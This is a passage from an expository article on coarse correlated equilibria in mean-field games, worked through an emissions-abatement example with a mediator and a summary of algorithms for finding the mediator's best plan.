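taken over five units of time. Everyone benefits from average abatement until it reaches 2. Effort is costly, and so is being far from the average in either direction. The average starts at 0.1.

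A single polluter cannot affect m, so the first two terms give it no reason to abate. It can only save effort and stay near the others. In the only ordinary solution, each polluter corrects its own random drift and the average stays at 0.1 forever.

The mediator draws a random rate Z and plans for average abatement to rise along the line 0.1 + tZ. Polluters who accept the plan learn Z, abate at that rate and correct their own drift as before. Those who decline don't know Z, so they can aim for the average they expect but will miss the actual one by more and more as time passes.

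That miss is the only punishment in the plan, so Z has to be uncertain enough for it to hurt. Let z be the mean of Z and v its variance. A polluter that declines can slacken off towards the end, which saves effort worth about 0.5z². It also avoids having to vary its effort with Z, which saves another 2.5v. But its unpredictable distance from the average costs it about 20.8v. Polluters therefore accept if 0.5z² ≤ 18.3v, which means that the standard deviation of Z must be at least 16.5% of its mean. For a game of length T, the exact condition is

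v ≥ z² tanh(T) / (T³/3 − T).

This makes sense only if T is greater than √3, about 1.73. In a shorter game, people who decline don't have time to drift far from the average, and uncertainty hurts those who obey at least as much as it hurts those who decline.

The best plan of this type has a mean rate of 0.495 and just enough uncertainty (a standard deviation of 0.082). The table compares it with the ordinary solution and the social optimum, which a planner could reach by dictating everyone's effort.

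| | Average abatement at the end | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary solution | 0.10 | −1.18 |
| Best linear CCE | 2.58 | 4.70 |
| Social optimum | 1.97 | 6.04 |

So a mediator with no power to enforce anything after the polluters sign up closes about four fifths of the gap. (All three payoffs include an unavoidable loss of 2.16 from random drift.)

However, the plan works only if polluters sign up to it. A polluter that has learned Z knows exactly how the average will move, and would gain about 0.13 on average by slackening off near the end. That gain is much smaller than the 5.88 the plan is worth to it, but it means the plan is not a correlated equilibrium. No correlated equilibrium improves on the ordinary solution here, because a polluter that has heard any recommendation does best to move a little less than it expects the average to move, and polluters cannot all move less than average.

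The acceptance condition also doesn't ensure that a plan is good. Because the condition depends on z², a plan in which everybody increases their emissions passes as easily as one in which everybody cuts them. With a mean rate of −0.5 and the minimum uncertainty, the payoff is about −19, yet each polluter prefers accepting the plan to refusing it while the others follow it. When a game has so many CCEs, the outcome depends heavily on who selects one and for what purpose.

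### Learning and optimising

In 2022 Paul Muller and colleagues published algorithms for learning both kinds of correlated equilibrium in mean-field games with discrete time and finitely many states and actions. Bonesini and colleagues explain that the definition Muller's group uses doesn't need a separate consistency condition, because the rest of the definition implies it.

As in ordinary repeated games, low external regret leads to a CCE. Methods that look for an ordinary solution often rely on Lasry and Lions's monotonicity condition, roughly that a state becomes less attractive as it gets more crowded. The two-sided game violates this condition because its players want to join the crowd. The learning methods for correlated equilibria don't require the condition.

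These methods find an equilibrium, but it may not be a good one. Campi and colleagues (2026) work in continuous time and look for the CCE that is best for a mediator with its own objective. This is hard because the population's path enters the costs nonlinearly, so the problem is not obviously a linear program.

They make it one by letting the mediator randomise over *occupation measures*. An occupation measure records how much of the population is in each state taking each action at each time. In the two-sided game, one entry might be that 50% of the population is on the right and holding in period 1. The laws of motion become linear equations between such entries. For example, the number of people on the right after a period is 3/4 of those who held there, plus 1/4 of those who held on the left, plus half of those who rested. Each occupation measure has its own population path, so the path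 is fixed once the mediator has drawn a measure. A plan is a probability distribution over occupation measures. The mediator's objective and a player's gain from any given deviation are both averages over this distribution, so they are linear in its probabilities.

Campi and colleagues use this to prove that a best plan exists. The set of CCEs is closed and bounded in the appropriate sense, and it isn't empty because it contains the ordinary solutions. Turning the plan back into definite recommended actions requires a convexity condition. To ensure that no CCE in the original formulation is better, they also assume that the population affects a player's costs but not how the player's state moves.

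To compute the plan, they put a price on regret, meaning the most that a player could gain by declining. The algorithm alternates between two steps:

1. Find the plan that minimises the mediator's cost plus the price times the regret, with a penalty for moving far from the previous plan.
2. Raise the price if the new plan leaves positive regret, and lower it, though never below zero, if regret is negative.

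The linear plans for the emissions game show how the price works. At a price of zero, the mediator wants no uncertainty because uncertainty lowers payoffs. It would choose a rate of 0.51 with certainty, and polluters would gain 0.13 by declining, so the price rises. Once the price passes about 1.27, adding uncertainty helps more by reducing regret than it hurts by lowering payoffs, so the mediator wants as much uncertainty as possible. Regret then turns negative and the price falls again. The penalty in step 1 limits these swings, and the guarantee applies to the average of all the plans along the way.

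After N steps, the averages solve the combined problem to within a constant times 1/√N, as measured by a standard gap between the two sides. The theorem further assumes that some plan makes accepting strictly better than every alternative, and that there is always a single best way to decline. Both assumptions have to be checked for each game. The theorem also needs the assumption that the population doesn't affect how a player's state moves, which excludes, for example, traffic in which a crowd slows everyone down.

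Nobody can run this algorithm exactly, because a plan is a distribution over an infinite-dimensional set. In the experiments, the mediator draws a single number from a normal distribution, and a neural network turns that number, the time and the player's state into a recommended probability for each action. Training adjusts the network and the mean and spread of the normal distribution. The convergence theorem does not cover this version, and it can miss plans that the network cannot represent.

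The first test was a flocking model, which is the emissions game without the benefit from average abatement. Its ordinary solution is already socially optimal, so a mediator cannot improve on it. The algorithm reduced the spread of its signal to almost zero and came close to the known lowest cost.

In the emissions game, the algorithm found a plan with a higher payoff than the best linear one. Average abatement ends at about 1.8 under this plan, closer to the social optimum of 1.97 than the linear plan's 2.58. Under a linear plan, players have to keep abating at the same rate until the end, even after the average has passed 2 and more abatement does harm, whereas the network's plan can level off. The two plans are not fully comparable, because effort is limited to between −3 and 3 in the experiment but not in the linear plan.

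Campi and colleagues then had the mediator maximise average abatement at the end, regardless of payoffs. The algorithm found a plan with more abatement and a lower payoff than before. Without a limit on effort, this problem would have no solution, because the mediator could raise the mean rate without bound and polluters would still accept, as long as it raised the uncertainty in proportion.
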